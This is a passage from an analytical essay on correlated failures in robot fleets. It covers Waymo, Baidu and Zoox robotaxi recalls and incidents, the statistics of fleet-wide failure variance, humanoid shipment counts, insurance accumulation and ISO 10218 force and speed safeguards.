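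That month, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco three feet deep, and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). This doesn't show that the defect had returned. The recall concerned faster roads, and a car that stops because of water may be behaving the way the recall was meant to make it behave, even if it blocks the street.

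### The school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 fifth-generation vehicles that December and again estimated that all of them had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

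Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes identified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo wrote that the feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

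This kind of interaction matters for robots that share only some of their software. If two companies had used the new prediction method and only one had a feature for clearing the way, only that company's cars would have made this mistake. The sceptics are right that the software around a shared model can determine whether an error does harm. But the example shows that a feature with no known problem can become dangerous when a supplier changes something else, so the maker can't rely on tests from before the change.

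The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, in the first case Waymo later identified, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such cases and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to release an urgent correction and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The whole fleet had therefore received the defect within a few weeks, and Waymo corrected the last car about two months after the wide release.

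Counts of the incidents vary because they measure different things. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NHTSA had opened its investigation after an Atlanta television station broadcast video of another case. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

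The 12 citations amount to about one for every 13,000 days of driving by a single car, so an average car would have gone 36 years between citations, even though every car had the defect. Police don't see every illegal pass, so the true rate was higher, but it was still low enough that an analyst comparing two cars' daily logs would almost certainly have found no correlation between their failures. School timetables linked the failures slightly, because cars could make this mistake only when the buses were running. Otherwise the cases were scattered across cities and weeks, as repeated failures would be.

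Austin reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, since the installation lasted until 17 November. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, and refused the district's request to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times.

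In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. A delay in installation therefore cannot explain most of them. The update may not have removed the original fault, or the cars may have had other reasons for passing buses. Either way, an engineer would expect the remaining fault to affect the whole fleet, because all the cars received the same update.

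### The freeway construction zones

The school-bus cases were spread over weeks, but several Waymo cars wrongly entered construction zones on a single day. On 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones five times, eight days after an earlier case. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software in the Bay Area cases may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, both of which are semantic errors.

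Seven cases in one day are too many to be unrelated. Even if such incidents had averaged one a day across the fleet, a much higher rate than the listed cases suggest, seven or more independent incidents would fall on the same day only about once in 12,000 days. A likely explanation is that a closure stays in place for hours, so every car that takes the same route faces nearly the same situation. Waymo did not tell NHTSA how many separate closures the seven cars had entered.

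The sceptics' argument that workplaces differ is weakest when many robots share a workplace. Fifty identical arms in one warehouse would all receive bottles from the same delivery, just as many taxis in one city pass the same roadworks. Differences between sites still limited the number of failures in this case. The seven cars were among the 3,871 recalled, and the cars in other cities did not encounter the Bay Area's cones.

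But the problem occurred in more than one city. The mistakes differed somewhat, since the Phoenix cars missed closure signs and the Bay Area cars drove between cones, but the April cases gave some warning of what could happen elsewhere in May. Jayaraj's remark that a fault on one factory line often doesn't generalise to the next would have been a poor basis for predicting this fleet's failures.

In April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to identify closures, and in May it imposed restrictions again. It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The software recognised construction zones more reliably, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more help from remote staff available to cars that entered a construction zone.

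Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed with cones. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

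California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles of both generations. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

This recall could provide better evidence than the flood did about errors that persist when the hardware changes, because it lists eleven incidents instead of one. Wilkins writes that the first eight involved fifth- and sixth-generation systems but doesn't say how many involved each, and the wording may only describe which vehicles the recall covers. If Waymo published the generation of the car in each incident and each generation's freeway mileage, outsiders could check whether the two generations made the mistake at similar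 rates.

A single update can protect thousands of cars within days, which would be impossible if every car had learned to drive separately. But any situation the update doesn't cover remains a risk in every car. Waymo's June software presumably handled the closures its engineers knew about, and the October cases revealed others.

### Cars that stopped together

The clearest example of a large part of a robotaxi fleet failing at once happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026; none of the Waymo recalls describes such a failure. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said the stoppage affected at least 100 cars. Police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the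 doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media said some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

A hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the same evening. Independent failures would not coincide like that, so the cars must have had a common cause. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and were still investigating, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That could mean a lost data connection, a fault in a central server, a bad software update or an error in the driving model itself.

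An error of judgement in the model seems the least likely of these causes. It would have stopped a hundred cars at once only if they had all met the same situation at the same time, and they were spread across the city's roads. A central fault could have reached them all wherever they were. This is only an inference from the timing, and Baidu's logs could prove it wrong. Until an investigator publishes the cause, the Wuhan stoppage is evidence that cars in a fleet can fail simultaneously, but not that a shared model's errors of judgement can cause this.

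The stoppage also affected companies whose cars had kept working. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, which prevented robotaxi companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). One fleet's failure can therefore hurt other companies even if they share none of its software. An insurer of several robotaxi companies would have to account for this risk separately from the risk of a shared technical fault.

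The cause was easier to identify in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across the city and Waymo cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo's San Francisco fleet had 800 to 1,000 cars, according to Gioino, who does not say how many stalled. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained at a hearing in March that emergency workers were having to move the cars themselves.

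The cars had trouble during the power cut because many of them faced the same difficult task, crossing a junction without working signals, at about the same time. They ran on their own batteries, so the outage did not stop them directly, as it would stop a factory robot on mains electricity. Their shared software determined how they responded at the junctions, and Waymo has since updated it. If a single signal had failed each week, the same weakness might have delayed a few cars at a time and attracted little attention.

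The San Francisco case can't show how much of the trouble came from Waymo's software and how much from the outage, because cars from another company would have faced the same dark junctions. To separate the two causes, an investigator would need to compare how differently built cars behaved at the same junctions that night.

### Emergency scenes and separately built systems

Comparing robotaxis from different companies can show whether systems with different software and hardware have trouble in the same situations. The best documented comparison is between Waymo and Zoox, an Amazon company. Zoox developed its own driving system and vehicle. When NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry, it described the vehicle as able to travel in either direction and lacking traditional driving controls.

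On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox vehicle approached a fire that emergency crews were fighting. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had closed the road with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar event in its records, but it recalled all 105 vehicles with the software and estimated that every one had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox updated the software on the vehicles in use on public roads on 15 July.

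Zoox first filed this recall on 8 July. The same day, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers about what it called a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. He rejected the idea that such scenes were rare "edge cases" and told the developers to focus on the problem immediately. The agency planned to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

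The letter seems to describe a weakness common to the whole industry, but it names no company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* judged that Waymo was plainly the target and noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the issue. The cases that journalists had documented also point mostly to Waymo. Gioino lists three:

- In Los Angeles in December 2025, a Waymo car drove into an active crime scene and could not follow an officer's directions to leave.
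- In Atlanta in February 2026, one drove past police cars at another crime scene.
- In Austin in March 2026, one blocked ambulances while police were responding to a gunman.

Waymo later issued another recall, for junctions where a person directs traffic, after a collision involving one of its cars. The car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, according to Claims Journal. Gioino's article also mentions Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin, but these involved objects such as trees, poles and trucks, not emergency scenes.

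Waymo has several documented emergency incidents and Zoox has one, which are too few to establish that Zoox does better. Waymo's June recall covered about 37 times as many vehicles as Zoox's July recall, so Zoox might have very few incidents even if its software were equally weak. The number of emergency scenes each fleet encountered would be a better basis for comparison, but neither company's recall reports give it.

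The letter and the Zoox recall may also be based partly on the same incident, so treating them as separate signs of an industry-wide problem could count one vehicle twice. Zoox told NHTSA about the smoke on 25 June and discussed it with the agency over the following days, so the smoke and fire mentioned in the letter could refer to that one event. Zoox decided on the recall the day before the letter, so the recall was not a response to it, but the earlier conversations may have influenced both.

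Even if both companies' cars often failed at emergency scenes, they might not fail at the same ones. The Zoox vehicle had trouble with smoke, while the Waymo car in Los Angeles had trouble with an officer's directions. A Waymo car might have stopped for the smoke, and a Zoox vehicle might have understood the officer. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on some of the same inputs, but nobody has published an equivalent test for robotaxis.

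Some overlap is likely. Emergency scenes combine unusual vehicle positions, poor visibility and instructions from people, all of which could be difficult for any system. Construction zones may be another shared difficulty. Reuters reported that an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025, but did not explain why.

NHTSA could measure how much the companies' failures overlap by staging emergency scenes and sending each company's car through all of them. Some scenes would have smoke but no cones, and others would have an officer briefly hidden by a parked ambulance. If Waymo's and Zoox's cars failed on the same scenes more often than they would if their failures were independent, the agency would know that buying cars from two companies gives a city limited protection. The test would provide the baseline for separately built systems that the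 robot experiments lack, though it would not show what happens when two makers share a backbone.

After one flooded car and one vehicle in smoke, Waymo and Zoox each reported that the defect was present in every vehicle they recalled. Amy Witherite, a trial lawyer, told Axios that Waymo describes each bad night as "an isolated incident". For these defects, that description is hard to reconcile with the companies' own reports.

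### The cases compared

The table lists what the cars had in common separately from when they failed. The hardware column shows how the affected vehicles differed, though in several cases the affected vehicles were all from one generation or model.

| Case | Shared cause | Hardware differences | Simultaneous or repeated | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Software could slow for a flooded lane without stopping | Two generations with different bodies and sensors, but only one car in the reported incident | One incident, which other cars could have repeated | Flood swept away an empty car; no injuries |
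| Waymo, school buses, from September 2025 | New predictions triggered a feature for clearing the way; cause of later cases unresolved | One generation in the recall | Repeated | Illegal passes, one with a student in the road; no collisions in the recall report |
| Waymo, construction zones, April–May 2026 | Software missed closures or gave priority to other hazards | One generation in the recall | Repeated, with five cases on one day and seven on another | Cars entered construction zones; the recall report lists no collisions |
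| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | Software did not reliably recognise and avoid closed lanes | Two generations in the recall; no published count for each | Repeated, with three cases on one day | No collisions or injuries; loss of freeway service |
| Waymo, San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Traffic signals failed across the city, and the cars shared their software | Not reported | Simultaneous | Blocked roads and delays to emergency vehicles |
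| Baidu, Wuhan stoppage, March 2026 | "System failure" of unknown origin | Not reported | Simultaneous, at least 100 cars | Passengers stranded for up to two hours; no injuries |
| Zoox, smoke at a fire, June 2026 | Software could miss heavy smoke | Zoox's own type of vehicle | One incident, which other vehicles could have repeated | Vehicle entered an emergency scene; no injuries |

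## Do small fleets make shared errors unimportant, and for how long?

Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November, but few companies have that many robots with arms doing useful work. Sceptics are right that a shared error can't do much damage in a fleet of 100 robots, where a weak correlation between failures hardly affects how many robots fail in a bad month. In a fleet of 100,000, the same correlation can be the main influence on that number, and the small fleet's record is almost no help in predicting this.

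### How the spread grows with the fleet

Suppose a fleet has n robots. Each fails in a given month with probability p, and every pair has the same failure correlation, ρ. Count each robot as 1 if it fails that month and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one robot's count is p(1 − p), and the definition of ρ makes the covariance between two robots' counts ρp(1 − p). The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n robots and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of failures, N, has

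Var(N) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The first part, np(1 − p), comes from chance events that affect each robot separately, and it grows in proportion to fleet size. The second part, which contains ρ, comes from whatever the robots share, and it grows with the square of fleet size. The two are equal when (n − 1)ρ = 1, or at about 1/ρ robots.

If p and ρ are both 0.001, the shared part becomes larger than the local part at about 1,000 robots. The table gives the standard deviation, which measures how far a month's failure count typically is from the average.

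| Robots | Average failures a month | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

A shared condition, such as a faulty update, could produce this correlation if it occurred in one month out of a hundred and raised each robot's chance of failing that month from 0.0009 to 0.011. In such a month, a fleet of 100 would have about one failure. A fleet of 100,000 would have about 1,100, compared with 90 in an ordinary month.

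No published study appears to have measured ρ for robots with arms, so the crossover could be far from 1,000. In the example of the confusing new bottle, ρ was 0.016, which puts the crossover at about 60 robots.

Fleet size also affects how often a shared defect causes failures, even when robots meet the defect at unrelated times and ρ may be zero. Suppose the situation that exposes the defect arises once in 10,000 robot-years. A fleet of 100 would encounter it about once a century, and a fleet of 100,000 about ten times a year. The small fleet's owner could reasonably ignore the defect, but the larger fleet's engineers could not.

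### What a quiet record can show

The owner of 100 robots would have trouble detecting the faulty-update process even during the bad month, when there is a 33% chance that no robot fails and a 30% chance that two or more do. Two or more also fail in about 0.4% of ordinary months. Because ordinary months are 99 times as common, a month with two or more failures is slightly more likely to be an ordinary one, and the owner would probably put the failures down to bad luck.

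With 100,000 robots, the bad month would be impossible to miss, but a large fleet doesn't make it come sooner. If the condition has a 1% chance of occurring each month, there is a 55% chance that it never occurs in five years. A maker that replaces its model every year has an 89% chance of retiring each version before the condition occurs. Millions of robot-hours collected in one year without the condition are therefore weak evidence about conditions that affect every robot at once, although they are good evidence about a worn gripper or a common kind of bottle.

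Real trials often involve far fewer than 100 robots. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes six humanoids from the Chinese maker AgiBot that worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November. They handled 1,730 tasks, and four finished the shift. One of the others walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin, and another could not stock shelves. Two robots of the same make therefore failed in different ways, as sceptics would expect. But six robots on one shift are too few to distinguish independent failures from weakly correlated ones, and Neely doesn't say whether the other five ever encountered the bin.

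### More than one make

Several makes of robot should fail together less often than one. Suppose a country has K makes in equal numbers. Two robots of the same make have correlation ρ(within), and two of different makes have a lower correlation, ρ(between). If the total number of robots is large, two picked at random are of the same make with probability close to 1/K. The average correlation is then roughly

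ρ(average) = ρ(within)/K + ρ(between)(1 − 1/K)

and it takes the place of ρ in the variance formula. Suppose ρ(within) is 0.001 and ρ(between) is 0.0002, for 100,000 robots that each have a 0.001 chance of failing in a month.

| Equal-sized makes | Average correlation | Standard deviation of monthly failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.00036 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.00028 | 54 |
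| Very many | 0.0002 | 46 |

Going from one make to five achieves more than two-thirds of the possible reduction in standard deviation. After that, extra makes help little, because the standard deviation can't fall below the level set by what all makes have in common. In this example, that level is more than four times the figure for independent robots. A common backbone, public training data, a national power cut or situations that are hard for any robot would all raise ρ(between).

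How to group robots depends on the cause of the failure. If a gripper pad slips on wet glass, the relevant group is robots with the same gripper. If a robot mistakes a bottle of solvent for water, the relevant group is robots with the same backbone model, and five makers that all use one backbone may count as little more than one make.

### How many robots there are

Market researchers disagree about the number of humanoids. For the first half of 2026:

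- TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 shipped worldwide, a count that ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) attributes to Smart Analytics Global.
- Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 worldwide.
- China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews.
- A Chinese industry report gave more than 40,000 for China, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

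Counts for 2025 differ just as much. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted about 7,000, but included only full-size humanoids for commercial and professional use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The research firm Omdia put the total at about 13,000, as TechNode (2026) reported in January, and its rival IDC put it at about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Counts also differ for Unitree, China's other large humanoid maker. Omdia credited it with 4,200 robots, while Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500.

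The latest count, by Counterpoint, is over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

Industrial arms are about a hundred times as numerous. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of them repeat motions an engineer has programmed, so they have no backbone that could misinterpret an image of a bottle.

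Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, but most of them only carry shelves and packages. Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said in October that Amazon has only thousands of robot arms that can pick up goods directly, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). The company expects that number to more than double during 2026. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to the IFR.

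Home robots are by far the largest group. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025. In the previous year, 97% of consumer robots were for domestic tasks, according to its *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025). Most of these are simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. They show that millions of near-identical robots can work in very different homes, but they can't cause some of the harms that more capable robots could, such as serving someone solvent mistaken for water.

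### How many work on their own

Shipments overstate the number of robots that could act on a shared semantic error. In Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, performance, research and data collection. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 of the 22,000 humanoids shipped.

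Many of those robots are in pilot projects. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's general secretary, said that carmakers typically have fewer than 100 in their plants, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed last year but only "low thousands" are working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The same article found three robots at the flagship customer of Agility Robotics, an American company.

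People also control some of the humanoids that appear to work alone. 1X sells its home robot NEO for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The IFR says current humanoid applications often need remote operation. An operator who sees a solvent label can put the bottle back even if the backbone misidentifies it.

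Counterpoint's totals for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoids. If 10 to 20% of them are working, in line with Zhou's estimate, that makes 5,000 to 11,000. Excluding those that follow fixed routines or have a remote operator, perhaps a few thousand run a learned foundation model without close supervision. No maker publishes this count, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

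Amazon's picking arms might add several thousand more, depending on what counts as a foundation model and as close supervision. Huxiu writes that Sparrow, which consolidates stock, uses foundation models to handle varied goods. Vulcan, another arm, takes items from crowded shelves. In a trial, it succeeded in 90.9% of the extractions it attempted but completed only 4,690 of 6,561 assigned requests, or 71.5%, according to BTW Media. Workers took over the requests that the system could not plan, which is different from checking the picks it confidently gets wrong.

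Amazon also has a model called DeepFleet, which directs the traffic of its warehouse robots and affects far more of them than its picking models do. Amazon expects it to improve the robots' travel times by 10%, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. DeepFleet doesn't interpret or handle goods, so its errors would be more likely to cause congestion than to put solvent in a box of drinks, but they could affect a great many robots at once.

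The sceptics are therefore broadly right about the size of fleets today. If a few thousand humanoids are divided among several makers and models, most fleets would have fewer than 1,000 robots, though perhaps not the largest. But a single contract can make a fleet too large to be protected by its small size. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027. If they all run the same software, that order alone would bring the fleet to the crossover in the example.

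### How different the robots are

The case for local failures also depends on the robots having different bodies, but two companies make most humanoids. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot shipped 43% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, Unitree shipped 31%, and the top five makers together shipped 86%. The top five accounted for about 73% of installations in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), so the market appears to have become more concentrated as it grew.

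When makers differ in size, the sum of their squared market shares replaces 1/K in the formula for several makes. This sum is the chance that two robots picked at random come from the same maker. It was about 0.29 in the first half of 2026, the same as for 3.5 makers of equal size. With the correlations used in the table, 100,000 robots divided in these proportions would have a standard deviation of about 66 failures a month, compared with 100 if they were all one make and 10 if they failed independently.

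A maker's market share is only a rough measure of common hardware. AgiBot sells three product lines, so two of its robots may have quite different bodies, while Unitree shipped mainly one series, the G1. Robots from different makers may also contain the same camera, computer or joint motor. A Chinese expert quoted by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) credited China's lower costs partly to its "deep supply base for key components". If several makers buy a depth camera that can't measure clear glass, their robots will all have trouble locating the solvent bottle, even if their arms differ. Market-share figures don't show how common shared parts are, so an investigator would need each robot's parts list to find out.

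Some makers build their own models. AgiBot is developing a foundation model, GO-3, and Galbot, the third-largest maker, has developed VLAs for industrial work. Separate models should make failures less correlated between makers, but each maker's robots could then share both hardware and a model.

Other companies are putting one model on many kinds of robot. Jayaraj reports that Skild AI raised $1.4 billion for a model meant to run on any robot. The company has worked with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, two established makers of industrial arms, and its model was to run on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston. If this succeeds, knowing an arm's brand will be little help in predicting which errors it might make.

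Installing a shared model on existing robots would also let fleets grow much faster than factories can build robots. Doing this on 1% of the industrial robots already in operation would create a fleet of 50,000, about as many as all the humanoids Counterpoint has counted since the start of 2025. Many older arms would need cameras and new controllers first, so this would take time, but fleets could still grow faster than forecasts of robot sales suggest.

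### How fast fleets may grow

Most forecasts put annual humanoid shipments in the hundreds of thousands by 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 that year, which implies growth of nearly 95% a year. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, excluding robots that makers build for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange page. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Tuoi Tre News. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026).

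These forecasters have little track record, because the market barely existed three years ago. The forecasts that can already be compared with results have been wrong, some too high and others too low.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| TrendForce, April 2026: Chinese humanoid output up 94% in 2026 | World shipments, nearly all Chinese, up almost 300% in the first half |
| Counterpoint, January 2026: over 100,000 humanoids installed in total by 2027 | About 54,000 from January 2025 to September 2026 |
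| Bank of America: 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 | Over 38,000 in nine months, by Counterpoint's count |
| IFR: 575,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 | Over 600,000 |

TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Surge 94% in 2026* (2026) looks far too low, unless growth collapses in the second half. Bank of America's forecast looks too high, since makers would have to ship about 52,000 humanoids in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. That forecast would be easier to reach using the highest Chinese counts, so its accuracy depends heavily on whose count is used. The IFR's error was small for industrial arms, on which it has decades of data. It had expected growth of about 6%, and the actual figure was 11%, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*. The IFR now forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

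The number of robots is on course to match Counterpoint's January forecast, but the kind of work they do is not. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, the firm expected logistics, manufacturing and automotive work to account for 72% of installations in 2027, but manufacturing and warehouse work accounted for only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. If that pattern continues, fleets will grow on schedule, but fewer robots than forecast will be doing risky physical work.

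AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If its cumulative output grew 95% a year, the rate IDC expects for the market, it would pass 100,000 in early 2029. At the same rate, a fleet of 1,000 working robots would reach 100,000 in about seven years. Small fleets may therefore protect the public from large bursts of failures for some years yet, but a maker choosing a backbone today could still be using models derived from it when that protection ends.

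### Many claims from one error

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean the risk that one event leads to claims on many policies. Li and colleagues, who include Munich Re staff, judged the combined risk to be substantial when models share algorithms, training data or a pretrained parent. Their experiments did not include robots, so insurers can't use the results to get a ρ for setting premiums.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 robots in the faulty-update example, and each failure costs $50,000. An ordinary month brings about 90 failures and costs $4.5 million. The month with the shared condition brings 1,100 and costs $55 million, about as much as a year of ordinary claims. An insurer that had seen only ordinary months would have set its premiums just 10% too low, but it might not have enough money in reserve when the claims arrived together. With 1,000 robots, the same month would cost about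 $550,000, which most insurers could easily pay.

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier. If the robots failed independently, the standard deviation of monthly claims would be 10% of the average for 100,000 robots and 1% for 10 million. With a ρ of 0.001, the standard deviation would stay at about 100% of the average however many robots the insurer added. Covering many makes would lower it to about 46% at best, given the correlations in the earlier table. To limit its losses from one model, an insurer would therefore need to know which backbone and software version each robot runs, as well as who made it.

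## How far do local safeguards confine the harm from a shared error?

An arm that mistakes a worker's hand for a folded cloth may press down on it, and so may every other arm with the same backbone. The sceptics' final argument is that local safeguards should limit the harm even if thousands of robots misjudge the same scene. Each robot has its own stop and its own limits on speed, force and workspace. Its safety hardware measures force independently of the backbone, so the arm should stop before it does serious damage.

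### Stops, zones and force limits

The main safety rules for factory robots are in ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU recognised the new edition in September 2026, so makers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

The standard requires every installation to have a protective stop, which halts dangerous movement when a sensor detects an intrusion. It also requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a reduced-speed function that can hold the robot to 250 millimetres a second or less. By default, the protective stop and the reduced-speed function must reach performance level d, at which hardware faults disable the function, on average, less than once in a million hours. Designers usually achieve this with two circuits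 that check each other, so no single fault removes the protection.

A monitored zone relies on laser scanners or light curtains around the robot. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm another 0.4 seconds to brake. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3, so the scanner has to trigger when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error. The scanner doesn't have to recognise the person, because anything that crosses the boundary stops the arm.

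Force limits allow contact but keep it mild. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the robot monitors the force or torque in its joints and stops if either exceeds a set value. It also monitors speed, since a fast arm would travel too far before stopping, and position, to keep the arm away from the head and neck. The limit is 140 newtons for a trapped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 110 newtons for the abdomen. A brief bump that the person can move away from may reach twice those values. DGUV based a separate pressure limit on tests of when pressure began to hurt 100 volunteers.

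None of these functions needs the AI model. The safety circuits measure what the joints are doing and can stop them whatever movement the model commands. DGUV also tells testers to ignore any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, which means they must switch it off or assume the worst case. Testers therefore can't count on a robot having learned to move gently.

Safeguards weaken the link between two robots' accidents, as the extra sensor did in the earlier example of a shared defect. If each robot's safeguards block 90% of the harm from the defect, the excess of joint accidents over the number expected from independent failures falls to 1% of what it would be without safeguards.

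### Hands, blades and solvent

How much a force limit blocks depends on what the robot has misidentified. Suppose a robot that helps in a kitchen makes five mistakes.

| The robot's mistake | What it does | Effect of a force limit |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a hand for a folded cloth | Presses on the hand | Stops the arm at about the point where it starts to hurt |
| Fails to notice a person | Swings its arm into them | Keeps the blow mild if the arm and its load are light and blunt |
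| Takes a knife for a spatula | Hands it over blade first | Little or none |
| Takes solvent for water | Pours a glass of it | None, because the robot touches nobody |
| Takes a lit hob for a worktop | Puts a cardboard box on it | None, because the danger is fire |

The knife is dangerous because cutting takes little force. Nolan, Hainsworth and Rutty (2017), in *Forces generated in stabbing attacks*, used a machine to push blades into pork and found that an ordinary kitchen knife pierced the meat at about 12 newtons and a steak knife at about 41. Earlier research put the force needed to break skin at roughly 35 to 55 newtons. A robot that stopped at 140 newtons could therefore stab someone without reaching its limit. If the robot holds out the blade and a person grips it, the person supplies the force.

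The robot can't enforce the pressure limit directly, because it can't measure pressure at the tip of a knife. Instead, the designer calculates the pressure beforehand from the shapes of the tools and objects, and sets a force limit to match. A force limit chosen for spatulas is too high for knives. The pressure limit for the back of the hand is about 200 newtons per square centimetre, and a tip that touches a tenth of a square millimetre of skin reaches it at only about 0.2 newtons. If the robot's backbone misidentifies the knife as a spatula, nothing prompts the robot to change the force limit.

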